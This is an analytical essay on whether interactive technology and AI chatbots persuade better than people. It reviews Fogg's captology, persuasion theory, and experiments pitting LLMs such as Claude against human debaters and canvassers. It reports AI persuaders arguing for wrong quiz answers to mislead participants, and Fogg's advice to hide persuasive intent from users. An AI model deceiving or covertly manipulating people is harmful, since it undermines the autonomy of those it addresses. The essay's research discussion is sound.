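# Whether interactive technology persuades better than people: Fogg's argument and the evidence

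## Fogg's claim that computers can out-persuade people

Persuasive technology is interactive computing designed to change what people think or do. Examples include a wristwatch that beeps when a runner slows down, a website that coaches smokers through quitting, and a chatbot that argues for a political candidate. The psychologist B. J. Fogg named its study captology, from the initials of "computers as persuasive technologies", and founded a laboratory for it at Stanford University. In his book *Persuasive Technology* (2003), he listed six advantages that computers have over human persuaders. Some years later he went further and said that in certain contexts a computer can do better than the best human persuaders.

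The claim that computers have several advantages over human persuaders is much weaker than the claim that they persuade better. A bicycle, for example, has several advantages over a car, but these alone don't make it the better vehicle.

### From a conference meeting to a book

Engineers built the first computers to calculate, store and retrieve data, not to persuade, according to the introduction to *Persuasive Technology*. Only a few systems of the 1970s and 1980s had persuasive aims. One of the earliest was the Body Awareness Resource Network (BARN), a late-1970s program that taught adolescents about smoking, drugs and exercise in the hope of changing their habits. Only a handful of people did such work until the late 1990s, when the internet arrived.

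When Fogg came to Stanford as a doctoral student in the early 1990s, he assumed that he was joining an existing field. In an undated interview, Affective Design's *An Interview with Dr. BJ Fogg*, he recalls that he took about two years to accept that there wasn't one. His first experiments tested whether a computer could change attitudes and behaviour. Some colleagues asked him whether he ought to be doing such research, and others assumed that the results must be artefacts of the method. In one of the experiments, according to a 2010 profile in MIT Technology Review, people were willing to do more work when the computer flattered them. Other laboratories repeated the findings, but Fogg thinks that the Tamagotchi did more to win over the doubters, because parents had watched their children cry over the death of a digital pet.

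The profile dates the word "captology" to 1993. It reached a wider audience in 1997, when Fogg convened a discussion meeting at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. His notice for the meeting, *Captology* (1997), still described the word as newly coined, and its examples were modest: a CD-ROM to entice children to eat vegetables, a pocket device to help students manage money, and a web agent to keep a retired couple working on their own home page. Participants found the subject promising but repeatedly had difficulty discussing it because they lacked shared definitions. Fogg (1998) tried to supply these in *Persuasive Computers*, and the book expanded on that paper. Fogg's website gives 2002 as the book's year of publication and says that most people ignored it at first.

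### What counts as persuasion, and whose intent it is

In his 1998 paper, Fogg defines persuasion as an attempt to shape, reinforce or change how people behave, feel or think about something. In the first chapter of his book *Persuasive Technology*, he defines it more narrowly as an attempt to change attitudes or behaviours, or both, without coercion or deception.

Both versions include the word "attempt", so a program that tries to get people exercising and fails is still persuasive technology. Calling a system persuasive therefore doesn't mean that it works. Fogg's definition also excludes deception, which matters for any comparison with people. A chatbot that changes someone's mind by inventing statistics has not persuaded them under this definition, and strictly speaking its success should not count in the machine's favour. Experiments that measure only how far opinions moved cannot distinguish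 persuasion from deception unless somebody also checks what the chatbot told people.

An attempt needs somebody who intends something. Fogg illustrates this with a rainstorm. People buy umbrellas because of it, but nobody meant them to, so the storm is not a persuasive event. (If an umbrella manufacturer could somehow bring on the rain, he adds, it might qualify as a tactic.) Computers are in the same position as the storm, since in Fogg's view machines have no intentions of their own. What makes a computer persuasive is that it inherits intent from people, and it can do so by three routes:

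- Endogenous intent comes from whoever designs or produces the technology. The makers of the Health Hero video games wanted children to develop good health habits.
- Exogenous intent comes from whoever hands the technology to someone else. A mother gives her son a Palm Pilot, an early pocket organiser, hoping that he will become more organised.
- Autogenous intent comes from the user, such as a person who buys a calorie counter in order to eat differently.

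Fogg concedes that these overlap and that inferring intentions is "tricky business". It also follows that the same object can be persuasive technology in one household and just an address book in another. He advises researchers to concentrate on endogenous intent, because in those cases designers build the techniques of influence into the product, whereas the mother with the Palm Pilot has to do most of the persuading herself.

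Taken literally, this theory compares persuaders who work through a machine with persuaders who work in person, rather than machines with people, because behind every persuasive computer is a company, a parent, a health service or the user. "Computers persuade better than people" is shorthand for saying that persuaders do better through a machine than in person, and it is harmless as long as it doesn't obscure who wanted the change.

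### Tool, medium and social actor

Fogg's other framework, the functional triad, sorts computers by what they do for the person using them. He illustrates all three roles with a thought experiment about an office that wants to recycle more paper. A computer in the recycling bin could weigh the paper and calculate how many trees the staff have saved. It would then be a tool, which gives people a capability they lacked and persuades by making an action easier, making it seem achievable, or supplying information for a decision. The same computer could show a picture of a tree that grows as the bin fills. It would then be a medium, which persuades by giving people an experience, in this case of cause and effect. If it thanked each person aloud, it would be a social actor, which persuades as a companion or coach does, through praise, support and the ordinary rules of manners.

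The social actor is the closest of the three to a human persuader. The chapter on it in *Persuasive Technology* begins with a story about police officers in southern California who answered a report of a man screaming death threats in his house and found that he had been yelling at his computer. Fogg says that computing products sometimes set off social responses of this kind, but acknowledges that no study had shown exactly how.

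By 2003 Fogg saw computers moving into work traditionally done by teachers, coaches, clergy, therapists, doctors and salespeople, which raises the question of whether they do it better than people. In 1998, however, he had warned researchers against a very similar question, calling comparisons between computer persuasion and persuasion from other sources "a dead end". An experimenter can show that one program persuades better than one video or one pamphlet, but the result doesn't extend to programs, videos and pamphlets in general because they differ in too many ways. He recommended comparing one aspect of computing with another instead. His examples were all media, but the same reasoning applies to people. Showing that a program persuades better than a particular group of volunteers doesn't show that it would persuade better than people with different training or incentives.

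In the same paper, he also advised judging persuasive computers by changes in behaviour rather than attitude. Behaviour is harder to change, it matters more to people who care about real-world outcomes, and researchers can measure it without relying on self-reports.

### The six advantages

The book makes two comparisons. The first is with traditional media such as television and print, over which Fogg claims computers have one advantage, interactivity. A billboard shows every passer-by the same message, while an interactive system can adjust to what the user does, needs or asks for. An early review of the book on downes.ca focuses on the user's participation, which it says is more engaging than receiving a message and so may be more persuasive.

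Interactivity doesn't give computers an advantage over people, though, because good salesmen have always adjusted their pitch to the customer's reactions. Fogg therefore listed six other advantages that he claimed computers have over people. *Persuasive Technology for Human Well-Being* (IJsselsteijn, de Kort and colleagues, 2006) summarises them, and Fogg's writings and those of his readers contain examples that fit each one.

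1. Computers are persistent. A program can go on asking for as long as it runs, "irritatingly so" in the words of IJsselsteijn and colleagues. Fogg's later example was a pill-bottle cap that reminds patients to take their medicine with lights and music that escalate. He told MIT Technology Review that such caps raise compliance from 50 per cent to between 80 and 90, though the profile cites no trial for the figure.
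2. Computers allow anonymity. People can seek help on a sensitive subject without showing their face to anyone. A teenager could consult a program like BARN about drugs without having to ask an adult.
3. Computers can store, retrieve and work on huge volumes of data, and so bring up the right fact at the right moment. FitLinxx, a system that the reviewer on downes.ca describes, connected to the exercise machines in health clubs, logged the weight lifted and calories burned at every workout, and set the totals against the member's goals.
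4. Computers can use many modalities, meaning the forms in which a message arrives: text, sound, video, graphics, animation, simulation. The book discusses a rowing machine that lets its user compete in a virtual environment.
5. Software can scale. Once a program works, its owner can copy it and send it to any number of people. A CD-ROM called *5-A-Day Adventures* had a character named HB who praised children for eating fruit and vegetables, and every disc carried the same HB. A school cannot order copies of a gifted teacher.
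6. Computers can be ubiquitous. They can go where human persuaders would be unwelcome, such as a bedroom or bathroom, or could not fit, such as the inside of a garment or a household appliance. Jeff, an office worker whose story opens a chapter of *Persuasive Technology*, wears his heart-rate monitor at the gym, through the day and sometimes to bed.

Fogg treats personalisation, the practice of fitting a message or its timing to the individual, separately from the list of advantages. He calls it tailoring and counts it among seven types of persuasive tool, which also include simplifying a task, making a suggestion at the right time and rewarding a target behaviour. The downes.ca review gives the example of a website in favour of tax cuts that asks visitors for their figures and calculates what each of them would gain. Such a site needs data about the visitor and the capacity to process it,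 which is the third advantage on the list. People tailor too, and a friend who knows someone well may do it better than any website, but in Fogg's argument the computer has a larger memory to draw on. In the interview, he says he thought this was leading to a "persuasion profile", a stored record of which kinds of appeal have worked on a given customer.

All six items describe things that people do badly or not at all, and they leave out what people do well. IJsselsteijn and colleagues call humans "arguably the strongest persuaders", even though they support the technology. Their reasons are that a person has an unmistakable social presence, can sense another's mood and the right moment to speak, and has a mostly intuitive grasp of praise, similarity and authority.

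### Fogg's change of mind, and three ways to read the claim

Fogg says in the Affective Design interview that until 2003 he himself believed no computer would ever match the most skilled human persuaders. The interview must date from 2007 or later, since it credits him with co-editing *Mobile Persuasion*, a collection published that year. By then he thought that computers could be more effective than people in certain contexts and that the number of such contexts would grow, which he called "kind of scary."

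If his dating is right, Fogg drew up the six advantages while he still thought that the best human persuaders would beat computers. The list was never an argument that computers are better persuaders overall, so it does not support later writers who cite it for that claim. He gives readers little evidence to examine for his change of mind, since he names no experiment and does not specify the contexts. He does discuss websites that record which strategies work on whom, and phones and in-car systems that reach people during their daily lives, but he offers these as reasons why the subject had become important, and only by implication as reasons why computers might win. According to IFTF's *Using computers to change what people think and do*, an undated set of notes on one of his talks from the blog of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation, Fogg predicted without qualification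 that computers would soon be the better persuaders. The same notes record his excitement about a different point, that persuasion could now be personal and reach a mass audience at the same time, which earlier tools could not manage.

So there are at least three claims here, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

The claim that computers out-persuade people can mean three things. The first is that one conversation with a machine changes a person's views or conduct more than one conversation with a human does. This is the most natural reading of Fogg's remark about the best human persuaders. The second is that a machine produces more change per dollar or hour of staff time. The third is that a machine has more effect in total, which depends on how many people the persuader reaches, how many of them engage, how often, and how long the change lasts.

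Whether a person or a computer persuades better can depend on whether the effect is measured per encounter, per dollar or in total. As an invented example, suppose that a door-to-door canvasser shifts opinion by an average of 4 points on a 100-point scale, at a cost of $20 a conversation, and that a chatbot shifts it by 1 point at a cost of 10 cents. The canvasser is four times as effective per encounter, but the chatbot is fifty times as effective per dollar, at 10 points against 0.2. The total effect also depends on how many people each reaches. If the canvassers hold 1,000 conversations and 2,000 people use the chatbot, the canvassers produce 4,000 points of movement and the chatbot 2,000. With 10,000 users, the chatbot would produce 10,000 points.

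Fogg's six advantages do not support these claims equally. Modalities and data could make a single encounter more powerful. Scale cannot, because copying a program does not make it more persuasive, but it lowers the cost of each further conversation and raises the possible total effect. Persistence and ubiquity mostly add encounters. Anonymity might both strengthen encounters, by making people franker, and add to them, by bringing in some people who would never have approached a human adviser. The total effect may not simply be the effect of one encounter multiplied by the number of encounters. Fogg wondered in the 2010 profile whether people who face more and more attempts to persuade them would develop "persuasive-technology fatigue". If they did, the large number of encounters that favours the machine on the third reading would weaken its performance on the first.

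## How each feature is supposed to persuade, and the theoretical objections

In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) reviewed decades of experiments and found that nearly every factor studied increased persuasion in some situations, made no difference in others, and reduced it in still others. Even expert sources sometimes made a message less persuasive. Fogg's advantages are factors of the same sort, and persistence, for example, can either wear down a refusal or harden it.

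### Careful and shallow thinking

Petty and Cacioppo explain the mixed results by how hard people think. People want their attitudes to be correct, but they can't examine every message they meet. Petty and Cacioppo use "elaboration" to mean how carefully a person thinks about the relevant arguments. It depends on motivation, such as whether the topic affects the person, and on ability, such as whether the person knows enough and is free of distractions.

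Their example is a tax reform proposed by the Secretary of the Treasury. One person takes the central route: he goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and reworks his own taxes under the new rules. Another accepts the proposal because the Secretary seems credible. Relying on a simple cue like this instead of weighing the arguments is the peripheral route. Most people fall somewhere between the two. Attitudes formed by the central route last longer, resist counter-arguments better and predict behaviour better, so a persuader who relies on cues may be more effective at first but less effective a month later than one who relies on arguments.

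Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) dispute the model's claim that the two routes differ in kind, but the tests below assume only that people think harder at some times than at others.

A computer that holds a large volume of data can offer more arguments than a person can, and it can choose the ones that suit the listener. *Artificial Influence* (2023) describes how an AI system could also generate many candidate replies and send the most persuasive one. Quantity and fit are separate mechanisms, and quantity can persuade by either route. Many good arguments may convince a careful listener on their merits, while a careless one may notice only how many there are, which is why Petty and Cacioppo include the number of arguments among their cues. Quantity can also work against persuasion by overloading the listener, because someone with too much to take in stops weighing the arguments and relies on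 cues or gives up.

An experimenter could test fit by giving everyone three arguments, chosen either for that participant or for somebody else. To test quantity, the experimenter could add weak arguments to strong ones. The longer list will be more persuasive only to people who judge by the number of arguments rather than their strength. If too many arguments overload people, persuasion should rise over the first few arguments and then fall, and it should start falling sooner when people have less time to read.

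Modality has a similar problem. Voice, video and simulation can make a consequence vivid and create social presence, the sense of being with somebody. Skalski and Tamborini (2007) describe the hope that the internet and virtual reality would persuade better than traditional media because users could control the exchange and interact with people on the screen. But a face or an animation also draws attention away from the argument. This distraction can weaken a good argument or help a bad one, because people notice less of what is right or wrong with it.

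An experimenter can separate the effects of presence and distraction by delivering the same script as text, voice and video, in one version with strong arguments and another with weak ones. Video should make both versions more persuasive if its main effect is presence, but if its main effect is distraction, it should make the strong version less persuasive and the weak version more persuasive. An experimenter who used only strong arguments might wrongly conclude that modality makes no difference, because the two effects could cancel out.

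Social presence can also be unwelcome. Fogg told Affective Design that designers could not use social cues as strongly as real people can before the experience "breaks or feels artificial". He attributed this limit to the technology of the time, which has since changed. His other example, a petrol pump that annoys customers by asking "how are you today" when they just want petrol, is less dated.

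### Persistence and timing

Persistence could work by giving people more chances to take in an argument, and by giving the persuader more chances to catch a weak moment. Someone who refuses on Monday may be tired or worried enough to agree on Thursday. If each request had, say, a 5 per cent chance of catching such a moment, twenty requests would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one yes (1 − 0.95²⁰). Few people would ask twenty times. *Artificial Influence* contrasts the limits of human patience with an AI that can keep talking for as long as its partner likes, and points out that months may pass between a patient's visits to a doctor who wants him to exercise.

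The calculation assumes that the twentieth request is as likely to succeed as the first. It will be less likely to succeed if people habituate, meaning that they stop noticing something that keeps happening, or if they get irritated. The relevant theory for irritation is reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in the 1960s. When people feel that somebody is threatening their freedom to choose, they want it back, and they may reassert it by refusing or by doing the opposite. If each refusal halves the next request's chance of success, even an endless series of requests has less than a 10 per cent chance of ever getting a yes.

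An experimenter could tell these mechanisms apart by randomly varying the number of requests and recording the answer to each one, counting people who switch the device off as refusing. The rate of agreement should rise from one request to the next if repetition itself persuades, and stay flat if the program only catches people at weak moments. A falling rate means habituation or irritation. Changing the sound or wording would help to separate these two, because novelty revives attention but doesn't placate someone who feels nagged. Stress is also worth recording, because *Exploring the Frontiers of Technology in Forensic Psychiatric Youth Care* raises the possibility that patients who don't follow an app's suggestions will suffer it unnecessarily.

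It is unclear whether a machine provokes more or less reactance than a person. A phone's owner may feel less pressure from it because it has no authority to resent and he can silence it without hurting anyone's feelings. For the same reason, the phone is easy to refuse, whereas a human nag succeeds partly because it is awkward to keep saying no to someone.

Ubiquity is supposed to help because a device that is always there can deliver a message at the right time and place, which is when Fogg thinks it works best. He calls this kairos, Greek for the opportune moment. In his 1998 paper, he argued that persuasive situations mostly come up in ordinary life, away from a desk, and urged researchers to work on specialised or embedded devices rather than desktop programs. But people may ignore a device that is always there. According to UI Patterns' *Understand user behavior*, a guide for designers,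 a prompt works only on someone who already has the motivation and ability to act. It distracts people who lack the motivation and frustrates those who lack the ability.

So a device that can reach its owner at any moment gains little unless its software has the data to identify the right moment. Without that data, ubiquity only lets the device persist in more places. An experiment could test whether timing matters by keeping the number of prompts constant and randomising whether each arrives when sensors indicate that the person is willing and able to act, or at an arbitrary time. If both kinds of prompt work equally well, ubiquity helps only by allowing more attempts. The experimenter also needs to record which prompts people notice, because a well-timed prompt can't show the effect of timing if nobody reads it.

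### Anonymity and trust

Anonymity lowers embarrassment. A teenager who can ask about drugs without giving his name may ask what he wants to know, and a persuader who knows his real worry can answer it. He may also find it easier to back down when nobody is watching. But anonymity also removes reasons to trust the adviser and to act on the advice. A doctor who gives bad advice can lose her reputation, whereas *Artificial Influence* notes that AI systems don't have reputational concerns in the way people do. And a patient who has told only a program that he will stop smoking won't have to face anyone if he doesn't.

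An experimenter can keep the advice the same word for word and independently vary whether participants believe it comes from a person or a program, and whether they have to give their names. These need to be varied separately because people can offer anonymity too, as on a telephone helpline. If embarrassment matters more, leaving out names should help a lot with advice about drug use and hardly at all with advice about recycling. If accountability matters more, anonymous participants will speak more frankly but then do less of what they said they would. To detect that second effect, the experimenter has to keep measuring after the conversation ends.

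### Recognising a pitch

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, complained that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics. In their model, people draw on this knowledge together with what they know about the persuader and the topic. Chen Xing's *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)* illustrates the model with telemarketing. Someone may take "limited time offer" as information on the first call, but after a dozen calls they recognise it as part of a script. Friestad and Wright call this a change of meaning. It usually weakens the tactic, though people sometimes respect a skilful pitch even when they recognise it as a pitch.

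The model gives a reason to be careful with early successes of persuasive machines. Fogg warns in his chapter on ethics that a technology's novelty can mask its persuasive intent. If so, some of a new machine's success comes from its users' inexperience and will shrink as they learn to recognise its tactics. Users could learn faster when a program gives a million people the same compliment, since they can compare notes. Tactics are harder to recognise when a system writes a new message for each person. An experimenter could test whether inexperience matters by explaining the tactic to half the participants beforehand, or by comparing newcomers with people who have used similar systems for years.

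Fogg's design advice fits the model closely. He told Affective Design that designers should play down the persuasive side of a product, so that users persuade themselves while "being unaware that they're being persuaded". This advice is hard to reconcile with a definition of persuasion that excludes deception.

### Atkinson's objection

All of this assumes that the computer is the persuader, which Atkinson (2006) thinks is a mistake. In *Captology: A Critical Review*, she argues that computers cannot persuade anyone of their own volition, because they are "machines that perform their designers' intent". In her view, people respond to computers socially only because people have no other way of responding. She concludes that the proper subject is computer-mediated persuasion, in which one human influences another through a machine. She compares the computer to a mobile library. Fogg had considered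 the label of computer-mediated persuasion and rejected it, partly because it would put his subject in the wrong discipline. He regarded the computer as a participant in the interaction.

Atkinson and Fogg hardly disagree about intent, since Fogg also holds that machines have no intentions of their own and only inherit them, so her complaint there is about his wording. They disagree about what counts as success, and this matters for comparisons between machines and people. For Atkinson, persuasion has to work, and it has to bring in a conviction from outside. A person who buys a calorie counter has already decided to eat less, so by her definition the counter persuades nobody, though Fogg counts it as persuasive technology. She also doubts that a drink-driving simulator persuades its users rather than educating them. She has a point, because a calorie counter should be compared with a dietitian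 whom the client has hired. Comparing it with a salesman facing a reluctant customer would unfairly favor the machine.

Atkinson's claim that the machine only mediates is less convincing, at least for newer systems. *Does personality matter* reports a division of persuasion into three kinds: between people directly, between people through technology such as email, and between a person and a computer. Atkinson in effect treats the third kind as a case of the second. That fits HB, the character on the fruit-and-vegetable CD-ROM, because his makers decided his praise in advance. It also fits the social websites Fogg discussed with Affective Design, where a site invites someone to look at her sister's photo album and the influence comes from "the people plus the system".

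It doesn't fit a program that composes its own arguments. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's model o3 tried to persuade human participants in a game, and made about twice as many disclosures to them as human persuaders did. No designer chose those disclosures for those participants. Fogg distinguishes macrosuasion, a product's overall persuasive aim, from microsuasion, the smaller techniques that serve it, and Atkinson accepts the distinction. In the game, people supplied the aim and o3 supplied the techniques. Atkinson is right that people remain responsible for the attempt, but the skill that determines whether it succeeds need not be theirs.

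A chatbot might also shift someone's opinion while answering an ordinary question, without anyone intending it. Neither Fogg nor Atkinson would call this persuasion. Atkinson coined the word "compusuasion" for such effects and wanted the field to take responsibility for them.

### What a comparison has to hold fixed

Fogg's 1998 warning against comparing computers with other media is a different kind of objection, because it applies even if computers do persuade. Fogg judged that virtually all earlier comparisons had serious weaknesses, including that too many things varied at once. Comparing a chatbot with a doorstep canvasser has the same problem, because the two differ in their words, their speed, the number of facts they can call on, whether the listener sees a face, and how awkward it is to leave. If the chatbot persuades more people, any of these differences could be the reason.

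His remedy, comparing one aspect of computing with another, works for single features, but it can never show whether a machine persuades better than a person. An experimenter who wants to know that has to decide what the comparison is for, and then choose what to hold fixed:

- To find out whether being a machine matters in itself, keep the words identical and change only what participants believe about their source.
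- To find out whether one feature matters, use a single system and switch the feature on for a random half of the participants.
- To find out whether machines do a particular job better than people, give both the same topics, time, channel, information and incentives (for a machine, instructions to win), assign listeners at random, and measure the same outcome. The words should be free to differ, since choosing them is the skill in question.

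Comparing performance at a job also takes many human persuaders, several systems and a range of topics. Otherwise the result again applies only to one program and one group of people. The choice of conditions can also favour one side. Text chat removes the canvasser's face and voice, while slowing a chatbot to human typing speed removes an ability that its owner would use. It makes sense to run the contest both with the speed limit, to compare the quality of what each side writes, and without it, to compare what each can do in the time available.

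### What people may have instead

Even *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) limits its finding to the people tested, who were strangers to their listeners and communicated in text. The paper suggests that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better. It also notes that much persuasion by text takes place between friends, or between doctors and patients, and that a machine's advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom the listener already knows and trusts. In a courtroom or a face-to-face negotiation, the persuader's standing, rapport and bodily expressions of empathy may matter more than they do in a text chat.

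Relationships help people persuade partly by giving them information. *What Makes a Message Persuasive* (2021) points out that an AI system lacks the full context of a relationship because some of it, such as face-to-face meetings, leaves no record. The system also lacks information about what favours the persuader could offer. This human advantage might shrink as people record more of their lives. Trust in a friend's advice is harder to copy because it comes from what the friend has done before.

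Physical presence adds social pressure. In Fogg's example, we feel indebted to a person standing in front of us who has done us a favour. But Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, found that people also return favours to computers, giving more help to one that had helped them than to a different one. Computers may therefore have some of this advantage too, though less than people do.

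A human persuader can also be persuaded. In his ethics chapter, Fogg lists as a concern that computers can affect emotions but can't be affected by them. When a friend concedes a point, it shows that she has listened, and conceding something in return feels fair. A chatbot can produce the same sentence, but a listener who suspects a tactic has less reason to respond in kind. However, a human's openness is a risk for whoever sent her, because a canvasser can be persuaded by the people she visits.

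## Experiments that set machines against human persuaders

For several years, experiments that compared machines with people found neither more persuasive overall. The meta-analysis *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) pooled the results of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants and found that, on average, machines were as persuasive as people. Machines were worse at changing what participants intended to do, but there was no significant difference in perceptions, attitudes or actual behaviour.

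That average covers machines as different as chatbots, robot journalists, virtual influencers, recommendation systems and AI doctors, according to CityU, the Hong Kong university where Huang works. The machines influenced behaviour more than people did when communication went one way, but not when participants could reply. CityU suggests that people assume a machine is accurate and objective until they interact with it. If so, the advantage came from participants' beliefs about machines, not from any skill at persuasion. The average therefore can't settle whether a chatbot argues better than a person.

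Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel's *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that directly compared people with large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If opinions on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, the models' lead would be half a point, and the true difference could plausibly be anything from about 1 point in the humans' favour to about 2 points in the models'.

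The individual studies disagreed far more than chance would explain, so models may persuade better in some situations and people in others, even though they tied on average. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and five used the early models GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. In one analysis, models did better relative to people in conversations than in single messages, by about half a standard deviation. But that analysis estimated six numbers from twelve data points and also found GPT-3 more persuasive than GPT-4, so it is weak evidence, as Hölbling and colleagues warn.

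In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) had a team of AI agents repeat the analysis, with a more favorable result for the machines. The agents included eight studies and calculated that machines led by 0.14 standard deviations. However, their question was broader, allowing comparison messages that no human had written, and they wrongly included a study of which messages people preferred. Taherinezhad and colleagues regard the two results as similar because they differ by less than 0.20, but that threshold is too wide to distinguish a tie from a modest lead.

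### A quiz with money at stake

People who have no reason to win may not try very hard, and many of the early experiments gave human persuaders no reward for success. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid both sides. (The 2025 meta-analysis already includes an early version of this experiment, so it isn't a later result that overturns the tie.)

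Researchers recruited 1,242 people online and gave 888 of them a quiz of ten two-option questions, with a reward for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either a person who earned a bonus for success or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the advice might not be helpful.

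Participants chose the answer that Claude argued for 67.5 per cent of the time, against 59.9 per cent for the human persuaders. Both figures overstate the persuaders' effect, because many people would have given the right answer anyway. People working alone got 70.2 per cent right, so a better measure is how far each persuader moved them from that baseline. Claude raised accuracy to 82.4 per cent when arguing for right answers and lowered it to 55.1 per cent when arguing for wrong ones. The human persuaders raised it to 78.0 per cent and lowered it to 62.4 per cent. Claude therefore led by about 4 points when arguing for right answers and 7 when arguing for wrong ones. Fogg's definition of persuasion excludes deception, so only the first lead counts as persuasion in his sense.

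Claude's lead in compliance also shrank during the quiz. It was about 13 points on the first question and fell by about a point with each further question, while the human persuaders stayed level. Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude was arguing for the wrong answer. After a quiz taker had remained confident of the right answer against Claude's arguments, compliance dropped from 72.6 to 60.5 per cent. The same experience with a human partner made almost no difference. This looks like the learning that Friestad and Wright describe, over just ten questions, although the random draw made Claude a much less reliable adviser than most real advisers would want to be.

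In a second experiment, overall compliance was 62.6 per cent with DeepSeek v3 and 59.3 per cent with human persuaders, not a significant difference. The human figure came from the first experiment, so this comparison wasn't randomised. Still, a lead for Claude doesn't guarantee one for other models.

Liu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the transcripts. Claude wrote about 70 words per chat, and the human persuaders wrote about 14. Claude also used more words like "completely" and "totally", and the statistical analysis linked these words to part of its lead, which suggested that Claude was more persuasive partly because it sounded certain. But messages that are five times as long differ in many other ways too, and nobody varied any of these features experimentally, so the analysis can't show that sounding certain caused the lead.

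### Debaters and canvassers

Fogg's claim was about the best human persuaders, not quiz partners recruited online. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026, later revised) describes four experiments that set AI against much stronger human persuaders. The experiments comprised 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees, all recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

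In the first three experiments, each persuadee rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. A program then randomly assigned persuadees, as they arrived, to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a control chat. They exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with their partner, typically six over 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human.

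The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. People may change their answer a little just because they are asked twice or have spent a quarter of an hour chatting, and subtracting the control group's change removes such effects. An effect of 8 percentage points (pp) therefore means that average agreement ended up 8 points higher than it would have after a neutral chat, not that 8 per cent of people changed sides.

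The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Their instructions told them to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in an earlier experiment. The human persuaders had strong incentives, apart from the first group:

| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Effect over control (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
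| 87 tournament-selected laypeople | £24 an hour; about £8 per conversation; prizes up to £1,000 | The tournament; topics 4 days ahead | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; prizes up to £1,000 | Topics 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; about £8.50 per conversation; prizes up to £1,000 | Chose the topics; 8 hours of paid research; practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |

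The researchers found the selected laypeople by running a three-week, four-round tournament with 1,154 competitors and inviting roughly the top tenth. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

Talent and preparation helped. The tournament winners moved opinion 2.5 points further than random laypeople, and the debaters did better still. Perhaps surprisingly, the professional canvassers did no better than the amateurs from the tournament, although their previous 10,000 conversations were presumably not typed. But the AI's effect was about 13 points in each of these comparisons, far larger than that of any human group.

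Because an average could hide a few exceptional persuaders, the researchers also estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. The highest was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. These estimates pull extreme scores towards the group average, which is sensible with so few conversations per person but makes exceptional persuaders harder to detect. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were higher than the AI's by a statistically significant margin, but chance alone would have produced about sixteen. The AI also did better on all ten topics, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among persuadees who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders.

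### Slowing the AI down

The second experiment tested two ways of closing the gap. One was to improve the humans. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, in which they could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written in their place at any moment. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about half as many factual claims again. Their effect was 9.7 points, the highest of any human group, but the improvement of about 1 point over their earlier performance was within the range of chance. The AI still led them by 4.1 points. (In the same analysis its lead before coaching was 6.0 points. The 4.6 in the table comes from a differently specified one.)

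The other way was to handicap the AI. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas the debaters had written 54 words and taken 95 seconds. The researchers made one version write about 55 words per message and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The program assigned persuadees at random to the fast or the slow AI, so this is good evidence that how much text a persuader can deliver in a given time caused much of the lead. The fast AI wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation. Coached debaters, who wrote 59 words every 110 seconds, would need about an hour to write that much. The experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of speed, because the slow AI wrote both less and more slowly.

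The researchers suspected that the extra text mattered because it contained more facts. An automated system counted about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation with the fast AI and 12 with the slow one. Listeners' ratings were consistent with this explanation. Slowing the AI down lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their sense that it understood them by only about 7. Listeners also found the slow AI more human.

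Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims they made accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words, including among human persuaders. Once the analysis controlled for the number of claims, whether the persuader was an AI or a human made no significant difference.

The evidence about the number of claims is weaker than the evidence about throughput. Nobody randomised the number of claims while holding everything else constant, and an AI with less room to write also has less room for examples, explanations and replies to objections. The researchers acknowledge that their data fit several mechanisms. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one that a particular listener cares about, or listeners may take Petty and Cacioppo's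 peripheral route and treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. Persuasion was still rising at 37 claims, so there was no sign of overload, but the returns diminished. The slow AI moved opinion by about 10 points with 12 claims, and another 25 claims were associated with only about 4 more points.

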